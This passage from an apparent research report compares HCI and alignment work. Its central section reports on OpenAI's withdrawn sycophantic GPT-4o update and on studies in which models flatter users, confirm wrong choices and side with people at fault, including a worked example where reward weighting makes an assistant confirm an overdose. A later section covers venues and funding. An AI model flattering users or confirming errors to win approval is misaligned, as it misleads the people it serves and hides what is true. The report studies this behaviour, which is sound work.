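The choice of measure matters as much as who checks it. In Anthropic's February study of agents built by its customers, 73 percent of actions appeared to have a person involved in some way, which the company treats as an upper bound. In the tester experiment, a person was involved in every dangerous command, and people approved 86 percent of them. A company could therefore report complete human review and still miss most of the harm. Outside evaluators would learn more by planting harmful actions among an agent's ordinary ones, then recording how many the classifier and the human reviewers each stop and how long each takes.

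Before Article 14 applies, a hospital could test its own oversight in the same way, by having physicians treat simulated patients and inserting wrong doses about as rarely as they occur in practice.

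## The sycophantic GPT-4o update: user trust as a goal and as a warning

Ordinary users also oversee chatbot companies in a way, by rating answers and deciding whether to come back. In April 2025 OpenAI followed such signals and released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The update flattered people so much that the company withdrew it within days, although the people who tried it before its release had liked it.

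### The release and the withdrawal

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, published on April 29, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a post on an alignment forum, called this explanation "paper thin." OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published three days after the company's first post, gave much more detail.

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models with several reward signals. These signals score whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published principles, and whether users like it. The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal,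 which had been limiting sycophancy.

The company called this an early assessment. Neither account gives the weights of the reward signals or shows what happens when the model is trained without the new signal. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down data are a plausible cause, but outsiders cannot tell how much the data contributed.

Before the release, the automated tests generally looked good. So did the A/B test, in which OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those of other users. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although the company was already researching related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI released the update because of the good test results, despite some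 testers' vague unease.

The update reached all users on Friday, April 25. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking launches over behavior or personality problems, even if the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good. It planned to let volunteers try some models early and to give more weight to hands-on testing by its experts.

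HCI researchers would recognize the last change, because expert review is one of their standard methods. In this case, a few experienced people noticed a hint of a problem that did not show up in the numbers. But the public heard about their unease because it turned out to be justified. If testers often feel that a model is slightly off, a company needs a record of how often they are right before it can decide how much weight to give their impressions.

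### How approval can reward flattery

Suppose a physician proposes a dose that is too high, and the hospital assistant can either correct it or confirm it. All the numbers here are invented. The main reward signal gives the correction 0.80 and the confirmation 0.60. Of the physicians who see the correction, 60 percent click thumbs-up, compared with 90 percent of those who see the confirmation, since most of them never learn that the dose was wrong. If $M$ is the main reward, $U$ the thumbs-up rate and $w$ the weight on users' ratings, the total reward is

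$$R = (1-w)M + wU$$

| Answer | $M$ | $U$ | $R$ if $w = 0.3$ | $R$ if $w = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the dose | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Confirms the dose | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.75 |

The confirmation scores higher once $w$ exceeds 0.4. The thumbs-up rates are the same in both columns, so a company could cause this switch just by changing the weights.

Training can turn such a small difference in reward into a large difference in behavior. If $\beta$ is the strength of the usual penalty for moving too far from the original model, training that fully succeeds changes the odds of the flattering answer as follows:

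$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times e^{(R_{\text{confirm}} - R_{\text{correct}})/\beta}$$

If the original model confirmed the wrong dose 10 percent of the time and $\beta$ is 0.01, the trained model confirms it about 94 percent of the time when $w$ is 0.5, and less than 0.1 percent of the time when $w$ is 0.3. Real training averages over many kinds of questions, so the change would be less abrupt. Still, the example shows how changes that each look harmless could make a model flatter users when a company combines them.

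### A fault in what training rewards

Alignment researchers had described this problem before the GPT-4o update. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised a poem or an argument more if the user claimed to like it. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of questions.

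Sharma and colleagues then looked for the cause in the ratings. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers using 23 features and calculated which features predicted people's choices. Agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors, although no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points. People also preferred truthful answers.

The researchers also tested the reward model that helped train Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception higher than a plain correction 95 percent of the time. That figure overstates the problem, because the plain corrections gave no explanation, while each persuasive answer was the best of 4,096 attempts. The reward model usually scored a correction higher when it explained the error, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the persuasive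 answer higher 45 percent of the time.

On this account, sycophancy is a fault in what training rewards, and Sharma and colleagues recommend oversight that does not depend on unaided, non-expert ratings. Wen and colleagues later found that training on approval led evaluators to accept more wrong answers, which supports that advice. But human ratings were only part of the cause. Sharma and colleagues found that some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, and that optimizing for the reward model increased some forms and reduced others.

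In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) have since argued that the ratings explain even less. They point out that agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy. In three large sets of human ratings, people preferred the more agreeable answer only slightly more often than the less agreeable one, and this preference was often clearest where agreement was appropriate.

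However, one dataset differed sharply from the average when users made unjustified claims about a moral or personal matter. In those cases, voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, preferred the more agreeable answer to the less agreeable one by 23 percentage points. In ratings by crowd workers the margin was 3 points, and in a dataset designed to capture diverse values it was slightly negative. Chatbot Arena's voters are the users themselves, whereas the crowd workers only imagined having written the request. The datasets differ in other ways too, but people may well find flattery more attractive when they are the ones receiving it. If so, thumbs-up data from ChatGPT's users would be riskier to train on than the ratings Sharma and colleagues studied.

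Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a larger overall effect from adding a profile of the user just before the question, which raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points across 14 models. This is awkward for OpenAI, which in its first account offered more personalization as part of the remedy, although the features it described let users choose how ChatGPT behaves rather than giving the model a profile of them. In its second account, OpenAI acknowledged that memory of a user can make sycophancy worse in some cases.

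### What flattery does to people

The human-centered account starts with the person who receives the advice. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, is the most thorough study of this kind. Myra Cheng, a computer scientist at Stanford, worked on it with colleagues in psychology and HCI. They first measured how often 11 models endorse what users have done, using 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. In every post they chose, the community had decided that the poster was. The models sided with the poster in 51 percent of cases on average. In an example The Decoder quotes, someone had left trash hanging on a tree in a park without bins, and GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable."

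The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being at fault in a conflict and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behavior. In the third, participants talked with a flattering or critical chatbot for eight rounds about a real conflict from their past. The table shows the estimated effect of flattery compared with criticism, in points on a seven-point scale.

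| Outcome | Imagined conflict, warm or neutral style (804 people) | Imagined conflict, reply labeled human or AI (801) | Own conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
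| Likelihood of returning for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People who received flattery were less willing to apologize or make amends. In letters to the other person in the conflict, 50 percent apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75 percent of those who received criticism. Yet the flattered group rated the adviser higher on every measure, and many people called the flattering model "objective" or "fair." A warmer or more neutral style made no significant difference to people's judgments of the conflict. Neither did labeling the reply as written by a human or an AI, although people trusted a reply more when they believed a human had written it.

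These experiments compare flattery with disapproval. None included a neutral adviser, partly because people often read neutral replies as approval, so the experiments cannot show whether flattery leaves people worse off than no advice. In the live chats, nobody knew who had really been at fault, so some participants may have been right not to apologize. The "dependence" in the title means that participants said after a single session that they intended to return, and intentions can differ from behavior. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants found an AI's advice much more convincing than a person's (5.0 against 3.5), but neither changed what they did when money was at stake.

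The two accounts complement each other. Sharma and colleagues explain why a model might learn to flatter, but they did not study how flattery affects people. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) see this omission as typical of training on human feedback, which treats people as a training signal rather than a research subject. Cheng and colleagues studied those effects, but an alignment researcher would object that their experiments cannot show why a model flatters, or whether a model that stops flattering in tests has also stopped elsewhere.

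### Calibrated trust and how to measure it

OpenAI's A/B test could not distinguish trust the model deserved from trust it gained by flattery. In *Trust in Automation* (2004), the engineers John Lee and Katrina See described trust as calibrated when it matches what a system can do. People overtrust a system when their trust exceeds its abilities, and distrust it when their trust falls short. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) explains that Lee and See distinguished trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behavior.

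The hospital example shows what calibration requires. Suppose a physician's first guess is right 80 percent of the time, so the odds are 4 to 1, and the assistant confirms 98 percent of right guesses. When the assistant confirms a guess, the odds that it is right become

$$\text{new odds} = 4 \times \frac{0.98}{\text{share of wrong guesses it confirms}}$$

If the assistant confirms only 10 percent of wrong guesses, its agreement should raise the physician's confidence from 80 to about 98 percent. If it confirms 60 percent of them, confidence should rise only to 87 percent. If it confirms 98 percent, confidence should stay at about 80 percent. A physician with calibrated trust would discount a sycophantic assistant's agreement, but Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that people do the opposite.

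Trust questionnaires ask people how much they agree with statements such as "I trust the AI's predictions," an item from *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024). Flattery can raise these scores without making the system more reliable. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski and Brühlmann, 2024) tested the most widely used questionnaire on 1,485 people and found that trust and distrust are two separate things, so a single score could rise while people remain as suspicious as before.

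**Behavior** is harder to fake, but it can also mislead. If the assistant repeats whatever dose the physician suggests, the physician will follow its advice almost every time, and the assistant will look highly trusted. Weight of advice, the measure from the apartment experiments, cannot be calculated in this case, because the first estimate and the advice are identical and the formula divides by zero. Even when the advice differs, people may follow it more because it has become more persuasive. Displayed reasoning, for instance, can increase acceptance of wrong answers as well as right ones.

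Companies like to measure return visits because they can count them without asking users anything. A person may come back because the last answer helped, or because the chatbot took their side in an argument and its flattery helped prolong the dispute. In its first account, OpenAI proposed giving more weight to long-term satisfaction, which would help when users eventually discover that an answer was bad. It would help less when they don't find out, for example when a user doesn't apologize to a friend and never learns that an apology would have saved the friendship.

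Measures of trust do not always agree. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) describes one experiment in which people's ratings of their trust in an AI did not match how much they relied on it. In another, with an unreliable robot, the researchers called trust appropriate only if both ratings and behavior matched the robot's reliability. OpenAI's A/B test did not include this comparison with reliability.

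A company could check its measures by including a deliberately sycophantic version in the test. If users rate that version higher and return to it more often, the company cannot use ratings and return visits to judge whether an update is safe to release.

### Sycophancy in newer models

Overt flattery seems to have declined since GPT-4o. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) cites an earlier study by Kirgis and colleagues that scored the intensity of praise and sycophancy in long conversations. GPT-4o averaged 1.66 in the ChatGPT interface and GPT-5 averaged 0.78.

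Subtler forms of sycophancy persist. In November 2026, Klem and Peters reported tests of ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on ELEPHANT, a benchmark by Cheng and others. Part of the benchmark presents the same conflict twice, once from each person's side, and measures how often a model tells both that they are not at fault. DeepSeek did this in 82 percent of cases through its developer interface, but in 43 percent on its public website.

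DeepSeek's result on this test was an exception. The public versions were generally more sycophantic than the developer versions, with odds of sycophancy up to 7.6 times as high. Companies add extra instructions to the public versions, often to make the chatbot warm and supportive. OpenAI's emergency fix in April 2025 changed instructions of this kind. A review that Klem and Peters cite found that 96 percent of 113 studies mainly tested the developer versions, so much of the published evidence may not describe what ordinary users experience.

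Researchers also dispute the tests' construct validity, meaning whether they measure sycophancy at all. According to Klem and Peters, ELEPHANT ranked Gemini as the least sycophantic of several models, while a test of factual agreement ranked it as the most. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, make a more basic criticism. They had a model rewrite critical Reddit comments more courteously. The rewrites scored as much more sycophantic, even though 98 percent of them kept the original verdict that the person was wrong. Training a model to score well on such a test might therefore make it ruder without making it less sycophantic.

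Isley and colleagues also asked 200 people to compare originals with courteous rewrites. People preferred the rewrites and expected the person in the wrong to be more likely to listen to a rewrite. Because both versions contained the same verdict, a more flattering conclusion cannot explain the preference. But these are still ratings and predictions, and the GPT-4o case is a reason to want evidence that people actually listen.

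Developers now also watch for the opposite error. In its documentation for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports much less sycophancy than in Sonnet 4.6 but also discusses "wet blanket" responses. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) presents a training method and reports how often the resulting models criticize people who did nothing wrong.

### Results that have crossed between the communities

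Researchers in the two fields have exchanged more results about sycophancy than about most of the topics in the earlier sections. Cheng and colleagues cite Sharma and colleagues' study first and use its explanation of how training on user satisfaction could encourage flattery. In the other direction, the paper on the new training method uses Cheng's benchmarks, and its ethics statement gives the harm Cheng and colleagues found as a reason for the work. Isley and colleagues combined a measure from Sharma's paper with three from ELEPHANT, then tested them against research on how people disagree with each other.

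Researchers studying sycophancy have made less use of the older research on trust in automation. Sharma and colleagues do not cite Lee and See, whose work is also missing from the main reference list of Cheng and colleagues' paper. Cheng and colleagues measured trust with a questionnaire from research on robots. Their results show that flattery raises trust, but not how far that trust exceeds what the model deserves. They could find out by asking participants how often they expect the chatbot to side with someone who is in the wrong, and comparing the answers with the measured rate of 51 percent.

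Cheng has also started to use interpretability methods. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, presented at a 2026 conference on language models, Cheng and another group of colleagues had models state their assumptions about a user, such as that the person wanted emotional support. *Social Priors* (2026) reports that these assumptions predicted how sycophantic the answer would be, and that the researchers could make a model more or less sycophantic by altering its internal representation of them. It also repeated part of the work on five versions of another model. In four of them, the assumption that a user wanted support predicted validating answers, though more weakly than in the original study. In the fifth, which its developers had trained to have an antisocial view of users, the assumption that the user was right predicted validation instead.

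## Venues, co-authorship and funding

Cheng has published on sycophancy in *Science* and at a conference on language models. Most researchers in human-centered AI and alignment reach a narrower audience, because the two communities usually publish in different places and depend on different funders.

### Where the two communities publish

HCI researchers present much of their work at conferences. According to NJIT's *NSF Student Travel Grant*, CHI, the conference on Human Factors in Computing Systems, has for years been the field's leading international forum. CSCW covers how groups use computers to work together, and IUI covers intelligent user interfaces. FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, attracts researchers in AI ethics and law as well as HCI.

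Reviewers at these conferences ask who took part in a study and whether the results support its claims about people. They accept careful interview studies as well as experiments. Authors who submit a paper to CHI in September typically present it the following spring. Bansal and colleagues posted their paper about the explanations experiment online in 2020 and presented it at CHI in 2021.

Alignment researchers have no equivalent of CHI. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, found no peer-reviewed conference devoted only to AI safety. To collect safety papers, they had to add work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, much of it preprints and blog posts. Some alignment papers go to general machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS, where reviewers usually expect a new method or benchmark and a comparison with earlier ones. Anthropic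 published its paper on natural language autoencoders itself, and the post that introduced the logit lens appeared on LessWrong, a sister site of the Alignment Forum. Readers on such sites criticize the work after publication.

The GPT-4o update shows what each publishing system is good at. OpenAI published two explanations within about a week of the release, but neither included experiments on how flattery affects people. Cheng and colleagues published such experiments in *Science* the following year.

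Each side has reasons to distrust the other's publications. Bo and colleagues interviewed a policy manager who worried that people believe company research because companies employ the best scientists, even though companies profit from making their models look robust. Another interviewee suspected that some safety researchers are prejudiced against academic work. A third pointed out that companies update their models so often that researchers cannot always test them with human participants.

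### Who writes papers with whom

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* measures how often researchers in AI safety and AI ethics write papers together. Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. Of these, 2,874 contained only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords, and 609 both. They then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 researchers who had written at least two papers.

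They found that 83.1 percent of collaborations were between two safety researchers or two ethics researchers. Even if people ignored field when choosing co-authors, many collaborations would still fall within one field. If $p$ is the probability that a randomly chosen co-author works on safety, the expected share is

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

The published percentages imply that $p$ is about 0.55, which gives roughly 51 percent. The observed share is well above that.

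But part of the difference comes from the method. Roytburg and Miller classified authors by the keywords in their papers, and co-authors share at least one paper. When two people write a safety paper together, it counts towards classifying both as safety researchers. Someone with only safety papers cannot have co-authored with someone who has only ethics papers, because their joint paper would count for both. Every collaboration between the fields must therefore involve people with some work in each, and the calculation assigns these people to one side. In the network, 51 percent of authors had such a mixed record. The researchers compared their result with networks in which they had shuffled the labels, but shuffling does not remove the similarity that joint papers create.

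The abstract also states that 5 percent of papers account for more than 85 percent of the connections between the fields. The results table is about authors rather than papers, and shows that the 5 percent with the most co-authors lie on 88.1 percent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. The figure was 86.4 percent when the labels were shuffled, so the concentration mostly reflects a few people having very many co-authors. A better sign of separation is that only 16.9 percent of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5 percent in the shuffled networks.

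These findings are only indirect evidence about the relationship between human-centered AI and alignment. The study compares AI safety with AI ethics, and its 12 conferences include FAccT but not CHI, CSCW or IUI. It would not count a CHI paper by an alignment researcher and an HCI researcher as a link. A more direct study would add those three conferences and, for each pair of co-authors, classify each person using only papers written without the other.

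### Shared problems without shared work

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied the content of papers rather than their authorship. They collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 on AI safety, then had a language model score how much each paper engaged with the other field and combined ideas from both. They classed 95.4 percent of the papers as disengaged. Three quarters of the ethics papers and 60 percent of the safety papers contained no reference to the other field.

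Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the tensions between the fields, but their scores cannot show that anyone refused. A paper on making image classifiers robust to noise counts as disengaged simply because ethics wasn't relevant to it. The researchers checked 272 of the scores by hand and at first agreed only moderately with the model. Agreement became substantial after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the higher figure isn't an independent check.

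Their comparison of topics is more useful. Both fields work on explaining AI systems, on whether tests measure what they are meant to, and on AI governance. In their work on explanation, ethics researchers study people who receive no explanation of an automated decision, or one they cannot act on. Safety researchers mostly study a model's internals to monitor and control it. Both also study interaction between people and AI, but safety researchers often treat the person as one of several agents in a system.

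Papers that engage with the other field tend to discuss values and governance, not technical methods. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh identified 59 papers that seriously tried to connect the fields. None of them dealt with making models robust, while 20 percent of disengaged papers did. The engaged papers raised problems such as opaque automated decisions more often than disengaged papers, but less often covered methods for transparency or explanation. The differences on explanation were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but they fit the pattern in this field, where researchers discuss shared problems more readily than they run joint experiments on them.

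The validity of tests may be the easiest place to start. Among the papers that engaged with the other field, about three quarters from each side questioned what evaluations can establish. One ethics paper objects that an evaluation can measure what a model does but not how it affects people's perceptions and behavior. A safety paper warns that a probe meant to detect truthfulness in a model's activations may actually detect whether a sentence contains a negation. Both concerns are about construct validity, and researchers could investigate them in a single study by showing people the output of such a probe.

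### How technical researchers view studies of people

Bo and colleagues come closer to this report's comparison because their "sociotechnical" category explicitly includes HCI and psychology researchers. They surveyed 93 people who work on AI safety or ethics and interviewed 17 of them. Of the 93, 32 did mainly technical work, 26 did sociotechnical work, 25 worked in governance, and 10 worked on philosophy or ethical theory.

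In every discipline, researchers rated studies of people as more useful to their work than their current practice would suggest. They were also more interested in field studies than in laboratory studies. The gap between their ratings and their practice may overstate their desire to run such studies, since calling a method useful takes no effort. Sociotechnical researchers both did and wanted more studies of people than technical researchers did.

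The survey also described four risks and asked how useful various methods would be for each. Some methods involved people, such as tracking employees' programming skills over time, and others did not, such as building an automated benchmark. Bo and colleagues fitted a model to the difference $D$ between the two ratings. Leaving out the term for governance researchers, it is

$$D = 0.74 - 0.32\,T - 0.38\,L - 0.33\,F$$

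Here $T$ is 1 for technical researchers and 0 for sociotechnical ones, $L$ is 1 if the risk is low, and $F$ is 1 if the harm is in the future. A positive $D$ means respondents thought methods involving people were more useful. The table gives the values the formula implies.

| Risk | Sociotechnical | Technical |
|---|---|---|
| Biased decisions (high risk, present) | +0.74 | +0.42 |
| Loss of programming skills (low risk, present) | +0.36 | +0.04 |
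| Human extinction (high risk, future) | +0.41 | +0.09 |
| Loss of languages (low risk, future) | +0.03 | −0.29 |

Bo and colleagues conclude that technical researchers undervalue studies of people, but this conclusion assumes that the sociotechnical researchers' ratings are the right standard. The disagreement in the table appears milder. For a serious harm that is already happening, technical researchers also preferred methods that involve people. For human extinction, they had almost no preference, which is not obviously a mistake. The methods involving people in that scenario were expert attacks on models and interviews with teams that had deployed them. The survey did not cover experiments on debate or on explanations for auditors, where the case for studying people is much stronger.

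The barriers to such studies help explain why technical researchers seldom run them. Across all disciplines, the biggest were lack of time, averaging 2.6 on a scale from 0 to 4, and lack of funding, averaging 2.3. Technical and sociotechnical researchers felt the shortage of money and participants about equally, but they differed on barriers related to knowing how to do the work.

| Barrier | Technical | Sociotechnical |
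|---|---|---|
| Lack of funding | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Lack of participants | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Uncertainty about methods | 1.9 | 0.87 |
| Preference for existing data | 1.7 | 0.71 |
| Ethics approval | 1.6 | 0.67 |

Some interviewees described pressure from advisors or colleagues. One student's advisor cared only about benchmarks and progress toward human-level AI, so the student planned to fit other questions into a PhD that still looked like ordinary AI research. A theoretical researcher feared that running studies of people would lead colleagues to dismiss the work as "woman" research. Others had scientific objections to existing experiments on people and AI. One considered them poorly designed, and another questioned how they measure trust, a criticism many HCI researchers share.

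Technical researchers also collaborated across disciplines less than the others. One interviewee said that people interested in human-centered AI have trouble finding the experts, and another wanted HCI researchers to approach the safety community instead of waiting for an invitation.

The sample limits how far these findings extend. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which exists to bring the two fields together, and 77 of the 93 respondents identified with more than one research area. Bo and colleagues expect the real divide to be larger, since skeptics of this kind of research were less likely to take part. That seems right for attitudes, but a company researcher with access to millions of users may face quite different barriers. Only seven respondents worked in industry, where much alignment research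 takes place.

### What a study of people costs

One interviewee had to abandon a neuroscience study of people using AI after losing a major grant. The study would have cost about $300,000, while another interviewee put the cost of a computational paper at less than $1,000. Bo and colleagues use these figures to show how unequal the costs are, but each figure is one person's estimate, and neuroscience is an expensive kind of human research.

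Many of the experiments on AI advice cost far less than that. Paying $5 to each of the 308 people who judged Theta's answers would have cost about $1,500. Neither this figure nor the $1,000 for a computational paper appears to include salaries, which are usually the largest cost. Experiments with experts cost more and take longer. Three interviewees working on health had trouble reaching medical specialists or patients, so a long study of physicians who use a dosing assistant could easily cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

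Alignment research can also be expensive. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base grant of $108 million for a new alignment organization. The remaining $52 million depends on how well the organization hires and how much computing power it needs.

### Who pays for the research

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) is a major public funder of HCI. NSF's *Future Computing Research (Future CoRe)* (2025) offers up to $280 million a year for as many as 600 awards across 11 programs. One program, Human-Centered Computing, funds research on technology that amplifies human abilities and on how the benefits and risks of computing arise. The solicitation does not specify this program's share of the money. A typical project gets $150,000 to $250,000 a year for three or four years, so the $300,000 study would fit within a single grant.

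That money has become less dependable. In May, Ross (2026) reported in *New Grant Disruptions at NSF* that new grants had "slowed to a trickle" and that the agency had suspended 18 grants to researchers at Berkeley. According to ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*, Congress gave NSF $8.75 billion for 2026, and the administration has asked for about $4.0 billion for 2027. Congress rejected a similar cut the year before, so this one may not happen.

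Alignment research depends much more on philanthropy than human-centered AI research does, and its funding is growing quickly. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and building up the field. The organization expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes one safety organization's funding from several philanthropies, including Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences.

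The UK government also funds alignment research through UK AISI, which launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million and has since raised the total to £27 million. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services are among the backers, so company money can influence alignment research at universities and nonprofits as well as inside the companies. Bo and colleagues cite this project and an earlier OpenAI grant program as examples of funding framed around technical topics. They think this framing discourages human-centered researchers from applying. Ohio State's *Event Recap* lists a similar offer from Schmidt Sciences of $300,000 to $1 million for detecting and steering deceptive behavior in language models.

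| Funder | Money available | Example of a grant |
|---|---|---|
| NSF, Future Computing Research | Up to $280 million a year | $150,000 to $250,000 a year for 3 to 4 years |
| Coefficient Giving, AI safety and security | Over $1 billion expected in 2026 | $160 million to Resolution |
| UK Alignment Project | £27 million in total | First round of 60 grants |

The amounts are not directly comparable because NSF's $280 million covers many topics besides HCI, and Coefficient Giving's total includes security and training programs as well as alignment. The difference in scale is still clear, since the grant to Resolution alone equals 57 percent of what NSF offers each year across all 11 computing programs.

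The funders also decide at different speeds. NSF accepts proposals at any time but sends them to review panels organized around target dates in September and February. Resolution's grant was confirmed six weeks after its first conversation with the funder, and Coefficient Giving took 12 days to approve $10 million for an institute to draw mathematicians into AI safety. A researcher who wants to test whether auditors can use a new interpretability tool might get an answer from a philanthropy before an NSF panel has met.

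### When one funder asked for both kinds of evidence

DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, has paid researchers to combine the fields' methods. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes a four-year effort in which teams developed machine-learning techniques and strategies for presenting explanations to people. The teams then assessed whether the explanations improved users' understanding, trust and performance, so a team could not meet the program's aims just by showing that its method described the model accurately. One contract was worth close to $8 million over four years, according to *Team investigates artificial intelligence, machine learning in DARPA project* (Daigle, 2017).

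DARPA's newer program, AI Forge, puts less emphasis on users. It supports university research on interpretability, control and robustness, which are largely alignment topics. According to DARPA (2026), its research agenda draws partly on a January 2026 workshop with eight leading American AI companies. DARPA planned to pay $750,000 to $3 million per project for up to a year, and NSF is a partner. DARPA also sought researchers by posting *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* on LessWrong, a forum the alignment community already uses.

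One of AI Forge's goals is AI that is "understandable to its operators," which depends on the operators as well as the AI. The program could connect the two communities if DARPA again measured what users understand, as it did in the earlier program, but HCI researchers will have little reason to join if it accepts a technical measure of interpretability as sufficient.

### Money, method or belief about risk?

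Funding probably explains the least about how the separation began. The founding papers of the two communities, from 2016 and 2020, did not cite each other's fields, and they appeared years before Coefficient Giving's recent expansion. In the survey by Bo and colleagues, lack of funding held back technical and sociotechnical researchers about equally. There is also enough money overall for alignment researchers to study people, since Resolution's grant would pay for more than 500 studies at $300,000 each. But funders have other priorities, and their growing budgets could now widen the separation.

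Training in methods better explains what individual researchers do. Many technical researchers see some value in studying people but do not know how to do it well, and the conferences they publish at give them little reason to learn. Training is also the easiest thing to change. An alignment team could work with an HCI researcher who knows how to recruit participants and obtain ethics approval. Roytburg and Miller suggest conference tracks with reviewers from both fields they studied, and the same arrangement could help here if CHI and the machine-learning conferences took part.

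Beliefs about risk are the hardest to measure. Bo and colleagues found no significant difference between disciplines in how severe respondents considered the four risks. But they measured imminence by asking how likely it was that each harm had already appeared, not when AI might become more capable than the people overseeing it.

The history and the funding suggest these beliefs matter a great deal. Alignment began with arguments about machines more capable than people, while HCI grew out of the trouble people had using existing machines. Coefficient Giving names the possibility of transformative AI within a few years as a main reason for giving more money and deciding faster. Someone who expects transformative AI that soon will find it hard to justify a two-year field study. One of Bo's interviewees estimated that field research might take ten times as long and yield a smaller sample.

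Resolution shows how such a belief can shape a research program. Its leader, Geoffrey Irving, co-wrote the 2019 call for social scientists to work on AI safety. Resolution now says that superintelligence might arrive in the next few years. It is seeking theorists, engineers and operations staff, but its announcement does not mention social scientists or experiments with people.

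## Proposals to treat alignment as interaction between people and AI

Several researchers, most of them from HCI, think human-centered AI and alignment researchers are largely working on the same problem. They propose treating alignment as something that people and AI systems work out during use, in addition to whatever developers train into a model beforehand.

### Is alignment a kind of human-centered computing?

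The strongest claim comes from *HCC Is All You Need* (Gilbert, 2024), which argues in about a page that alignment is just one type of human-centered computing (HCC), the academic field that contains HCI. HCC researchers have spent over 40 years trying to make technology do what people want. They ask who the people are, how designers can find out what they want, how stable those wishes are, and whether the technology is good for them. Alignment researchers could use this work instead of reinventing it, and Gilbert suggests that perhaps nobody needs the word "alignment".

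In a hospital, a physician may want a quick confirmation while the patient wants the right dose, so "what people want" can have two answers.

Gilbert also states the argument as an equation, apparently as a joke about machine-learning papers. Slightly simplified, it is

$$\{(AI, L) : AI \in \arg\min_{AI'} \int_{\mathcal{H}} L(AI', h)\,dh\} \subset HCC$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the space of what people want, and the loss $L$ measures how badly a system serves a particular want $h$. Any system that minimizes the total loss falls within HCC. But someone has to measure $L$, and alignment researchers worry about models that perform well only while someone is measuring their performance.

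Gilbert avoids this difficulty by limiting the claim to the "sensible kind" of alignment named in the title, which excludes the kind that grew out of worries about artificial general intelligence. This limit makes the claim nearly true by definition. Judging by their titles, only two of Gilbert's 43 references come from alignment researchers.

Jessica Hullman (2024), a computer scientist, gave a more qualified answer in a post on a statistics blog. Hullman thinks HCI can help quite a bit with alignment, but not in the way machine-learning researchers want. She compares the HCI researcher to a consulting statistician. A client asks for the right technique to get an answer out of a messy dataset, and the statistician says answering the question requires different data.

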